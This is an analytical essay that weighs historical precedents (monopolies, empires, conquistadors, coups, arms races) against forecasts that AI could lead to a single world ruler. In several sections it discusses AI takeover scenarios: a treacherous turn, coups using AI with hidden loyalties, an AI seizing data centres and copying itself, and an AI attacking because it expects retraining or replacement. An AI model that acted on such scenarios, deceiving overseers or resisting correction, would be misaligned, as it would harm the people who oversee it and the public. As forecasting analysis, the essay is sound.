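Hanson has complained that people who expect one unified AI ignore how often others have overestimated the ease of building huge firms and large, unstructured software systems. A critic replied that the success of deep learning, which trains large networks with little hand-designed structure, is evidence that AI differs from earlier software. That reply is stronger about software than about firms, because a large network can work well as a single system without making it any easier to run a million copies of it as one company.

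Rivals are the second limit. Standard Oil's share of refining had fallen to about two-thirds by 1911, partly because competitors used newly discovered oil fields. Leaders can also lose to newcomers. According to GeekWire's *Amazon knocks Walmart from the top spot on Fortune 500*, Amazon entered the ranking of American companies at number 492 about twenty years before it reached first place. But only four companies have led that ranking in 72 years, so a leader can keep its place for a long time.

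Distance and differences between products have often let many companies survive in the same industry. A baker in Lisbon, for example, doesn't lose customers to a better baker in Osaka. An AI company can sell the same system everywhere, and Carvalho expects that a few companies in Silicon Valley and China could dominate the industry worldwide. He adds that this depends on how cheaply others can catch up with the best models. If they can do so quickly, a leading company would face rivals wherever it sells.

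Finally, governments can break up a monopoly or stop it from buying competitors, but this takes years. The American government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and won in 1911. It sued Google over search in 2020 and won its first ruling in 2024. A firm that doubled its output every six months would produce 256 times as much after four years. Antitrust law also stops at national borders, and no world authority could break up a firm that its own government protects.

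Governments may even help an AI company grow. Carvalho describes an "AI black hole", in which politicians who want growth and fear foreign competitors exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. These companies then buy up much of the rest of the economy, including energy and logistics, and become partners of the security services. He considers this an unlikely but serious risk and sees competition policy as a critical tool against it. In his scenario, the government no longer limits the companies but shares power with them. Both the United States and China would have such companies, so the result could be two dominant blocs instead of one.

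### From a large share to rule

Whether a given share is enough to rule depends mainly on how many opponents there are, whether they act together and what the share consists of, so Barnett's figure of 80 percent has no special importance.

A model of combat by the engineer Frederick Lanchester illustrates the effect of division. Each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If both sides fight equally well, a force of size a that destroys a force of size b has √(a² − b²) left. Suppose that one party has 30 percent of the world's forces and seven others have 10 percent each. If the leader fights them one at a time, it wins all seven battles and has √(900 − 700), or about 14, left. If the seven unite, they destroy the leader and still have about 63 of their 70.

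The same calculation can be applied to a Pareto-like world with 100 holders and s = 1, where the leader has 19 percent of the total. The leader could defeat the other 99 one after another and keep about 60 percent of its original force, although together they would outnumber it four to one. One holder can therefore be able to conquer the rest even when nobody is close to a majority. The model leaves out alliances, fortifications and nuclear weapons, which make such a campaign harder, and plunder, which makes it easier.

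A party with a very large share may still be unable to rule if that share depends on other people's cooperation. According to Fortune, Walmart founder Sam Walton liked to say that customers could fire everyone in the company by spending their money elsewhere. Musk's fortune consists largely of stock in his companies, so its size depends on what investors will pay for that stock. It was above 900 billion dollars by 3 December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026), which attributes changes in the ranking to share prices. To spend such a fortune on an army, its owner would need people willing to buy the stock and others willing to sell the weapons.

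One of Barnett's readers raised the case of AIs that could own property but had no part in political decisions. If these AIs acquired over 95 percent of all capital within a few years, human governments might tax or confiscate it. Whether governments could do so would depend on who controlled the police and the army, and by then AIs might be running those too.

Barnett also doubts that an agent able to take over would want to. War destroys resources and carries a risk of defeat, so a strong party may do better by trading within a system of law. A critic answered that this depends on how much the winner would gain. A war that set the winner back 50 years might seem worthwhile if it could then use the resources of the solar system. Barnett's reasoning is weaker for a party that expects a permanent victory than for one that expects to remain one of many.

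Past monopolists were also subject to a higher authority. Judges could dissolve Standard Oil because the American state stood above it, and Parliament could take India from the East India Company. A party that dominated the whole world would have no authority above it, only rivals it had not yet defeated. Past monopolies therefore show that one competitor can win nearly all of a market, but their defeats in court are poor evidence that anyone would stop a competitor that also controlled the courts.

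## Empires, conquests and coups

States have usually competed without a court or government above them, so they resemble AIs fighting for control of the world more closely than firms do. Some groups of states stayed divided for centuries, while in others one state came to dominate the rest. A few hundred soldiers have sometimes brought down an empire, and a few officers have sometimes taken over a country in a day.

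### How often one state dominated its region

According to balance-of-power theory, no state can dominate a group of rivals for long, because the others arm themselves and join forces against it. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases from outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years, and finds no general tendency towards balance. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), reports that the outcome in its cases was "over and over again" hegemony, which it defines as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy. It counts a region as dominated if one state has political and military control over most of it.

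| Region and period | Leading state | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Near East, 900–600 BC | Assyria | Dominated the region until the Babylonians and Medes destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BC | Persia | Greek cities drove back its invasions |
| Mediterranean, from about 200 BC | Rome | Conquered every state around the sea |
| India, 600–232 BC | Magadha | Ruled most of the subcontinent under the Maurya kings |
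| China, before 221 BC | Qin | Conquered all six of its main rivals |
| The Americas, 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas | Each dominated its own region until Spain conquered it |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | Korea and Vietnam accepted its seniority but mostly governed themselves |

Greece is the only case in this list where balancing clearly succeeded. Yet none of the dominant states was a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even within the world known to its people. Rome bordered the Parthian Empire. Qin came closest, but nomads to its north stayed independent, and the dynasty collapsed after fifteen years. Several of these regions are also famous because an empire formed there, so the list may make empires look more common than they were.

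*The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System* (2004), by the political scientist David Wilkinson, avoids this last problem by classifying the distribution of power at fixed intervals, whether or not anything dramatic was happening. It covers Egypt and the Near East at every tenth year from 1500 to 700 BC, which gives 81 observations. More than three great powers shared the region in 36 of them, three did in 15, and two did in 6. A single superpower stood above the rest in 21, and in 3 more the superpower also had hegemony. No state ruled the whole region as an empire in any of the observations.

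One state was clearly on top 30 percent of the time, but this base rate depends considerably on the starting date. If the count starts in 900 BC, when the case study of Assyria begins, the figure is 10 observations out of 21, or 48 percent.

The differences between regions are larger still. *The Globalization of the World Systems* (Wilkinson, 2004) compares four early groups of states. Only south-west Asia usually had several great powers, while north-east Africa, where Egypt ruled, was usually under an empire. None of the four became steadily more centralised. India had an unusual tendency towards one or two great powers between 500 BC and AD 1800, according to *Analysis of Power-Structure Fluctuations*, a statistical study in *Structure and Dynamics*.

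In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on balance-of-power theory and concluded that they give strong reasons to reject balance as the "normal condition" of international politics, though he thought a weak version of the theory might survive. For AI forecasts, this means the mere existence of several strong rivals is not good evidence that they will keep each other in check.

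### Why neighbours rarely stopped a rising state

Wilkinson also asked how the neighbours of a rising state responded, and what later brought it down. He examined seven rises and six declines.

| Change | What Wilkinson found | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| A state rises above the rest | Most others submit to it or join it | 2 |
| A state rises above the rest | Others resist separately and fail | 4 |
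| A state rises above the rest | A coalition forms in time but loses | 1 |
| The leading state declines | Its rulers turn to domestic affairs | 2 |
| The leading state declines | Rebellion or civil war weakens it | 4 |

Coalitions also formed against Assyria after it became dominant, and they lost too. An alliance of Babylonians and Medes destroyed Assyria in 612 BC, but that was after another Assyrian civil war and outside the period Wilkinson covers.

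Kaufman and colleagues offer several explanations for such failures. Fighting a rising power uses up resources, and every state gains if another does it, so each is tempted to wait. States are often unsure which rival is the real danger, and may help a new conqueror by weakening an old one. A distant power can look safer than a weaker one next door. The rising state can also bribe some of its opponents with a share of the spoils. A threatened state could copy its rival's army or administration instead, but such reforms usually take something away from powerful people at home, who resist them.

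Most of these problems could affect companies and governments facing a leading AI project. A smaller company might prefer a profitable partnership with the leader to an alliance against it, and two governments might each hope that the other will take on the burden of confronting it.

Kaufman and colleagues add that one state can dominate more easily if it has better methods of administration and can use its conquests to gain more power. Ancient conquerors gained farmland and taxpayers, but needed officials and garrisons to hold them. An AI that seized a data centre might be running more copies of itself there within hours, and those copies could also do the administrative work. Conquest would then add to its power faster than it did for Assyria or Rome.

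An AI's power might also decline differently. Assyria's rivals recovered largely because Assyrians fought each other, often over who should be king. An AI doesn't die of old age and leave several heirs. If its copies stayed united, it would avoid the most common cause of decline in Wilkinson's cases.

### Larger empires and fewer states

The political scientist Rein Taagepera measured the area of the largest empires over five thousand years and found that the record size rose greatly, mostly in three jumps around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. *U.S. Hegemony* (2025) notes that larger and more hierarchical societies developed in a somewhat similar way in the Americas, in Oceania and in parts of Africa, Europe and Asia that had little contact with one another. This suggests that the causes lie within such societies rather than in a single historical accident.

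Some forecasters have extended the trend until one state covers the planet. The projections in the table assume that the record area grew at a constant percentage rate from each starting point to the British Empire of 1920, and that it will keep growing at that rate until it reaches 149 million square kilometres, the world's total land area.

| Starting point | Area in million km² | Share of the world's land | One state covers all land by |
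|---|---|---|---|
| Assyria, 670 BC | 1.4 | 1% | about AD 3070 |
| Persia, 500 BC | 5.5 | 4% | about AD 3780 |
| Mongol Empire, 1270 | 24 | 16% | about AD 4300 |
| British Empire, 1920 | 35.5 | 24% | |

The dates differ by more than a thousand years because the growth wasn't steady. The trend they describe has also reversed for now. No state has been as large as the British Empire since it broke up.

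The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were around 600,000 independent political units, from villages to empires, about three thousand years ago. There are fewer than 200 countries today, and he expected a single world state by about AD 2300. At a constant rate of decline, the number would have halved roughly every 260 years and would not reach one until around AD 4000. But the trend has recently reversed. The United Nations had 51 members when it began in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because colonies became independent.

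European history shows that a fall in the number of states also need not lead to a single ruler. When the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, the Holy Roman Empire in central Europe contained about 300 largely self-governing states. Seven countries now cover most of that territory, so the number has halved about every 70 years. Nearly all seven belong to the European Union and NATO. Yet Europe as a whole has had no single ruler since 1648, because coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Small states disappeared, but a few large ones continued to limit each other's power. AI companies could similarly merge until only three or four were left, and then remain separate for a long time.

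Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio, who argued that Europe stayed divided because new powers on its edges, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly joined the struggle against the strongest state. A conflict over the whole world would have no outside powers to join it. New AI projects might play the same role, but only if they could still catch up with the leader.

### No state has yet ruled the world

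The simplest argument against a singleton is that none has existed in five thousand years of states. If each century counts as one case, there has been no world ruler in 50 cases, and Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 2 percent chance of one in the next century.

For most of that time, world rule was physically impossible. Rome and China could not have fought each other, because their armies could not cross the distance between them. From about 1850, steamships and the telegraph allowed one government to send forces and orders to every continent within weeks or months. Fewer than two centuries have passed since then, and if we count them as two cases, the rule gives 25 percent. The long record therefore shows very little about a world in which one party can reach everyone. Regional history is more relevant, because armies could reach their rivals within a region.

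The record since 1850 is short, but it includes states that had an opportunity to dominate the others. Britain had the strongest navy for decades, and the United States was for a few years the only country with atomic bombs. *Unipolarity is not over yet*, published in 2024, argues that the world still has one superpower if we measure advanced military forces instead of wealth or population. Even so, the United States is a long way from ruling the world, because it cannot give orders to China or Russia, which both have nuclear weapons.

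People have also predicted world rule before and been wrong. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human extinction, a collapse into barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. He reasoned from the causes at work, as Yudkowsky recommends, and expected hostile powers with atomic bombs to use them. None of the three happened. Governments came to believe that nobody could win a nuclear war, and for the rest of the century nobody built a missile defence reliable enough to change their minds. Anyone who now predicts that AI will lead to a single ruler has to explain how AI will end that stalemate, for example by making it possible to find and destroy every missile before launch.

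### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, published by AI Impacts, describes three commanders who made conquests with a small fraction of their opponents' resources. It uses them to argue against a simple model of takeover, in which a party must have more power than the rest of the world combined before it can rule, and so must start as a great power or grow much faster than everyone else.

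| | Hernán Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | Francisco Pizarro in Peru, 1532–33 | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1507–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, about 900 at the final siege | 168 when he captured the emperor | Usually about 1,000 |
| Main advantages | Steel, horses, and boats built for the lake around the capital | Steel, horses and surprise | Ships with cannon, and forts |
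| Local allies | Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities | Inca factions and subject peoples | Some local troops |
| Disease | Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520 | An epidemic may have killed the previous emperor and led to a civil war | Little or no help |
| What Europeans controlled afterwards | Central Mexico, for 300 years | Most of Peru, though an Inca state held out until 1572 | Several ports, including Goa and Malacca, but little land |

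Afonso is the most useful of the three for Kokotajlo's argument, because his opponents knew about guns and had lived with the same diseases as Europeans. Portugal was a small, poor country on the far side of Africa. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes its plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there. Afonso was usually heavily outnumbered, yet he had completed the plan by 1513.

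That date is early, since Afonso failed to take Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz, at the entrance to the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Portugal never closed the Red Sea for long, and by the middle of the century large amounts of pepper were again reaching Europe that way. Afonso's success shows that a small force with better ships could control several important ports, but he did not conquer the great states of India or Persia.

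Kokotajlo also sees the conquests of Mexico and Peru as precedents for what AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it expects to win. The Aztec ruler Moctezuma received Cortés as a guest in his capital, and Cortés took him prisoner. Pizarro invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting and captured him there. Whoever held the ruler of a highly centralised empire could give orders through him for a time.

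Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian, had not studied the cases in detail, and did not think they proved anything about AI. Before reading further, he predicted in *predictions questions about conquistadors* that he would rank steel armour as most important for Cortés, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, though he gave that exact order only a 20 percent chance. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read some history books and that his overall opinion had not changed.

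### What historians have corrected

The familiar story of a handful of Spaniards defeating an empire comes largely from the Spaniards. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* points out that their letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the native population to excuse Spanish brutality. Soldiers who hoped for rewards from the king also had good reason to leave their allies out of their accounts.

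Historians such as Matthew Restall emphasize the role of Spain's native allies in the conquest of Mexico. Spaniards were perhaps one in a hundred of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital. The people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought for their own purposes. On this account, a large coalition of Mexican cities won the war with Spanish help. The conquest still shows that a very small partner can end up ruling a coalition, though not that 500 men can overpower millions. It helped the Spanish that Spain could send more people and weapons, that the allied cities had no common leader, and that epidemics killed most of the native population over the following century.

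In 1644 a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall because he wanted their help against rebels. The Manchus, who were far fewer than the Chinese, then ruled China until 1912. An AI that started without an army might gain power in a similar way if rival governments or political parties each saw it as useful against the others.

The importance of disease in the Spanish victories is still disputed. It killed one Aztec ruler during the war and weakened the defence of the capital. But Europeans also conquered places where disease did not favour them, including ports in Asia, and in much of Africa it killed them instead. Kokotajlo therefore treats disease as a contributing factor but not a strictly necessary one. His argument is sound for trading ports but less convincing for whole empires, since nobody can test whether Spain would have conquered Mexico without smallpox.

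The three commanders didn't keep what they had won, either. Cortés lost the government of Mexico within a few years, rival Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the king of Portugal replaced Afonso in 1515. The lasting gains went to the Spanish and Portuguese crowns, each of which was one of several powers in Europe.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo's three cases are all successes, and many similar expeditions ended badly:

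- In 1517 Maya warriors drove Francisco Hernández de Córdoba out of Yucatán, and he died of his wounds.
- In 1521 people in Florida fatally wounded Juan Ponce de León, who had come to found a colony.
- In 1521 and 1522 the Chinese navy defeated Portuguese ships off the southern coast of China.
- In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico.
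- From 1539 Hernando de Soto led about 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States. He died on the way, about half his men were lost, and they conquered nothing.

Cortés himself lost hundreds of soldiers when the Aztecs drove him from their capital in 1520, and might easily have joined this list.

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* has the same problem on a larger scale. To support the idea that a superintelligence could seize power, the essay cites the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese, the Normans and the Manchus, the rise of the East India Company, and the Bolshevik takeover of Russia in 1917. These cases show, as intended, that such things have happened before. But the essay selects cases in which the stronger or better organised side won, so they can't show how often small groups succeed.

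The missing failures matter differently depending on whether we ask if a particular AI takeover attempt would succeed or if any would. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 expeditions set out, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success. Anyone joining one should have expected to fail. But the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent, and that was the chance that mattered to the people living in the empires. If many AI systems can attempt a takeover, a low success rate for each would give little reassurance.

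The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a failed attempt by an AI could alert people, who might then improve their defences or shut down similar systems. The Aztecs and Incas had no network for sharing such warnings, and Atahualpa seems to have known little or nothing about the conquest of Mexico eleven years earlier. News of an AI's attack on one country would reach every other government within hours.

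### Coups and revolutions

The data on coups are much better, because researchers have recorded the failures too. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the head of government. They count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which almost exactly half (227) succeeded. Assuming an average of about 140 countries, that is one attempt per country about every 19 years, though most took place in poorer countries and stable democracies had very few.

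The roughly even success rate overstates the chance that a random group of officers could take over its country, because people who see no chance rarely try and the count leaves out plots that the police discovered before anything happened. The rate also measures only control of one country for a week, and none of the 227 successes gave anybody control of the world.

A small group can often carry out a coup because most of the army does not fight. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains coups as coordination problems in which officers want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war. Plotters who seize the broadcasting station can therefore win by announcing that they have already won. In 1917 the Bolsheviks took telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations in the Russian capital before their rivals could agree on a response. They then had to fight a civil war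 lasting several years to keep control of the country.

Rulers also depend on cooperation. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Just over half of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is partly because, when very many people join strikes and protests, some of the officials and soldiers the ruler relies on refuse to obey.

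### Coups without human supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence on other people. The report is about systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. It describes three ways in which such systems would make coups easier:

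- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but such systems would not.
- Someone could build systems with a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company might order its AI workers to hide this loyalty in the next generation of systems, which would then pass it on, until an army bought robots that carried it.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to design weapons, plan a campaign or take control of military robots that were already in service.

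Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, if they could keep other forces from intervening. Plotters might therefore need to control only part of an automated army. Strikes would put little pressure on the new ruler afterwards, since AI systems could do the strikers' work. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped with the coup, and might leave behind AI systems that pursued the ruler's goals indefinitely.

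If this is right, the coup statistics understate the danger. They include coups that failed because soldiers changed sides or crowds blocked the streets, and they contain few cases from rich democracies, where plotters could not find enough supporters.

The same reasoning can also support the opposite forecast. In Singh's account, plotters win because soldiers abandon the government once they think it has lost. Robots that follow the law regardless of who seems to be winning would not do this, and a country defended by them might be harder to take over than any country today. Much therefore depends on whether the robots obey the leader or the law when the two conflict. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also warns that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards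 before seizing power.

A coup seizes one country, so the claim that it could lead to control of the whole world needs a separate argument. Forethought argues that very rapid progress might make one country far stronger than all others, so that whoever seized it could go on to control the rest. Past coups are evidence only about the seizure, and the claim that one country would become so dominant needs other evidence. If several countries stay roughly equal, a coup in one of them would produce a dictatorship that still faced other powerful countries.

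### Whether a strong party would choose war

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out the standard version of Barnett's argument that a strong party does better by trading than by fighting. Suppose two parties dispute something worth 100. The stronger has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 70 (80 − 10) to the stronger party and 10 (20 − 10) to the weaker. Any deal that gives the stronger party between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting.

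One of Fearon's explanations for why wars still happen applies especially well to AI. A deal is worth little if the other side will soon be strong enough to break it. Suppose two parties are equally strong this year and dispute something that yields 10 a year for ten years. One of them expects that by next year its rival would have a 95 percent chance of winning a war. If it fights now, it can expect half of 100, less 10 in losses from fighting, which is 40. If it waits, the rival could expect 0.95 × 90 − 10, or 75.5, from a war next year, so the rival would accept no less than that in a deal and would leave at most 14.5. Even if the rival gave up all of the first year's 10 as compensation, the party that waited would get at most 24.5, so it does better by attacking now. An equal split for all ten years would give each side 50, which is better than war for both, but the rival cannot bind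 itself to it.

Rapid progress in AI could create this situation. A government might bomb another country's data centres this year if it expected that country's AI to leave it defenceless next year. An AI that expected its developers to replace or retrain it might attempt a takeover while its chances were still poor. Barnett's argument is strongest when power shifts slowly or when an outside authority can enforce agreements, and neither condition might hold in a race between fast-improving systems.

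The legal system Barnett relies on restrains strong parties mainly while others can enforce it. The Roman general Sulla broke the law when he marched his army into Rome in 88 BC, after his opponents had taken a command away from him, and so did Napoleon when he overthrew the French government in 1799.

Barnett also argues that an AI should be less interested in defeating human beings if they are weak, because they would be no threat. But if people still held most of the world's land, power stations and chips, an AI could gain a great deal by taking them, and the less resistance it expected, the less it would expect to lose in a war. Bargaining would not help the weaker side much. Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 100. If the stronger side would win a war with a probability of 99 percent and lose only 0.5 in the fighting, it can demand at least 98.5, and the weaker side would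 still have no reason to fight.

Many of Assyria's neighbours accepted bargains of this kind. Wilkinson recounts that when Tiglath-pileser III marched west in the 730s BC, Tyre begged for pardon and paid tribute, and Israel survived in reduced form because a pro-Assyrian party seized power there. Israel stopped obeying a few years later, and the Assyrians captured its capital in 722 BC.

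## Leads in technology races and in AI today

Fearon's bargaining problem is worst when power shifts quickly. In a race between AI developers, the size of the shift depends on the leader's head start and on how fast the systems improve.

### How much a lead is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same growth path, but the second stays a time L behind the first. If their capacity doubles every D, the leader always has 2^(L/D) times as much as the follower. Capacity can mean output, computing power or anything else that doubles steadily.

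| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.01 times | 1.05 times | 1.4 times |
| One month | 1.06 times | 1.3 times | 4.5 times |
| Three months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 90 times |
| One year | 2 times | 16 times | 67 million times |

Two weeks is close to the doubling time Hanson got by extrapolating past jumps in growth. AI hardware is growing far more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that additions of new AI computing capacity double about every nine months. At that rate, a developer with a three-month lead would be adding about 1.3 times as much new capacity as its rival.

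The formula assumes that the follower gets nothing from the leader. If the leader's methods leak after a month, the follower is never more than a month behind, and at a two-week doubling time the ratio is 4.5 instead of 90. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could erase the lead overnight. If both developers buy chips from one manufacturer, neither can expand faster than the manufacturer can deliver, and the manufacturer has a commercial interest in keeping both customers. The formula also assumes that growth continues. If the leader reaches some limit and stops, the follower reaches the same limit three months later.

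### Kokotajlo's argument for a gradual takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one project could get a decisive lead even if AI improves gradually across many firms. People who expect gradual improvement often conclude that nobody will get such a lead. Kokotajlo starts from Christiano's suggestion that the future will be like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still sees at least a 30 percent chance that a single project, or its AI, will be able to take over the world.

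He used the Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about nine games in ten. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had a 400-point advantage over the whole world of 1910. He thought that since the industrial revolution, a lead of 30 years over everyone else would have been enough to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between three years and about four months.

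Kokotajlo then modeled how one project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project can use every published discovery as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets knows more than any other, even if its rivals together discover far more. He thought that leaks and spying would not speed up along with the technology, because the people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and still took four more years to make its own.

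The comparison with 1910 is weaker than it looks, because Germany's 1939 army depended on imported materials and on industries that hardly existed in 1910. Its tanks and aircraft would soon have run out of fuel and parts in 1910. Past technology leaders also struggled to keep their secrets. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but in 1789 a former apprentice, Samuel Slater, sailed to the United States and built cotton-spinning machines there, largely from memory. Kokotajlo knew of the British attempt and replied that secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from one AI company.

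He later found a more serious error himself, and wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If everyone's research then speeds up tenfold and the leader still has 30 secret ideas, the rival is less than four months behind, and the leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

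Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind supplies 90 percent of the acceleration, the first car's lead in seconds shrinks greatly.

Each row of the table above holds the lead L fixed while the doubling time D falls. That is right for secretive projects that do nearly all their own research, but if projects rely mostly on shared research, L falls too. If the doubling time drops from a year to two weeks and a three-month lead shrinks in proportion, to three and a half days, the leader is still only 1.2 times ahead.

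Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. One reader suggested that hoarding ideas becomes easier if technology speeds up and spying does not. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company that took over the American government from within, not one that went to war with it. He thought the company's own AIs would probably have taken over the company first.

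### Leads in weapons and space

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares when countries acquired strategically important technologies, such as nuclear weapons and rockets. The leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next country. He argues that if an AI can go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, the first project will probably complete this transition before the second starts it. If the transition takes years, several projects will probably be going through it at the same time, and if it takes months, either could happen.

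The dates below are the standard ones for five races of this kind.

| Achievement | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb tested | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb tested | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
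| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |

The length of some of these leads depends on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage design like the American one until 1955. Yuri Gagarin had already orbited the Earth when Alan Shepard flew in May 1961, but Shepard's flight lasted fifteen minutes and did not reach orbit. The first American orbited the Earth ten months after Gagarin. Anyone who measures the gap between two AI developers also has to decide what counts as catching up.

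None of the five leads produced a world ruler, but only the first gave one country a weapon that no other country could match. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years. It had nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and slow bombers would have had to carry them deep into Soviet territory. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and American voters wanted their soldiers home. In 1946 the American government proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused.

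By 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union about five. Even that sixtyfold advantage was not clearly enough to conquer one large country without unacceptable losses. Likewise, a developer with 90 times its rival's software capacity would not necessarily win, because it might have no more land, factories or soldiers than its rival.

It is less clear how to count this case. If the American lead was too small for world rule, the monopoly is one of the many leads that were never decisive. If it was large enough and the government chose not to use it, the case is evidence about one democracy's restraint. Bostrom thought an AI might lack several of the things that hold human governments back, including internal disagreement and a reluctance to risk what they already have. If he was right, the years from 1945 to 1949 would be a poor guide to what an AI would do with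 the same opportunity.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpy progress

A developer can also gain a lead all at once, by finding a large advance before anyone else. The atomic bomb is the usual example. Thousands of improvements went into it, and none alone would have caused any explosion, but together they raised the power of a single bomb from a few tons of TNT to about 20,000 tons. Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones.

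Hanson thinks AI progress, like progress elsewhere, is not very lumpy. Economists who study innovation usually find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he adds that progress may well be lumpy in a narrow technology, but that "lumpy local changes aggregate into smoother change over wider scopes." For instance, if a system's usefulness is the average of a hundred skills, doubling one of them raises the average by 1 percent. To leap ahead at mental work in general, a team would need a breakthrough much larger than any that has transformed a single field.

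The averaging works only if each advance affects few skills. A better training method can improve coding, mathematics and planning together, and then the gains don't average out. This is a serious gap in the argument because leading AI systems get most of their skills from one training process. Training methods themselves may still improve in small steps, however.

Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. Larger advances should attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citation counts. Researchers had already found that citation counts, when divided by the average for the paper's field and year, have nearly the same distribution in most fields. In that distribution, the most cited 10% of papers get somewhat less than half of all citations, and the top 1% get roughly an eighth. Hanson expected recent machine learning papers to show much the same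 pattern, and offered to change his mind if they did not.

Hanson noted that his opponents could object that a paper's citations might depend on its rank within its field and not on the size of the advance. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the second or a thousand times better, and every field would produce the same curve. He thought this unlikely. The test has since become weaker because AI companies keep many of their most valuable methods secret, so nobody can cite them.

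Yudkowsky's favourite evidence on the other side was AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in October 2017. It learned the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Yudkowsky stressed that discarding everything people knew about Go had made the program better. It had also improved very quickly without redesigning itself, so an AI might quickly pull ahead without the self-improvement he had based his 2008 case on.

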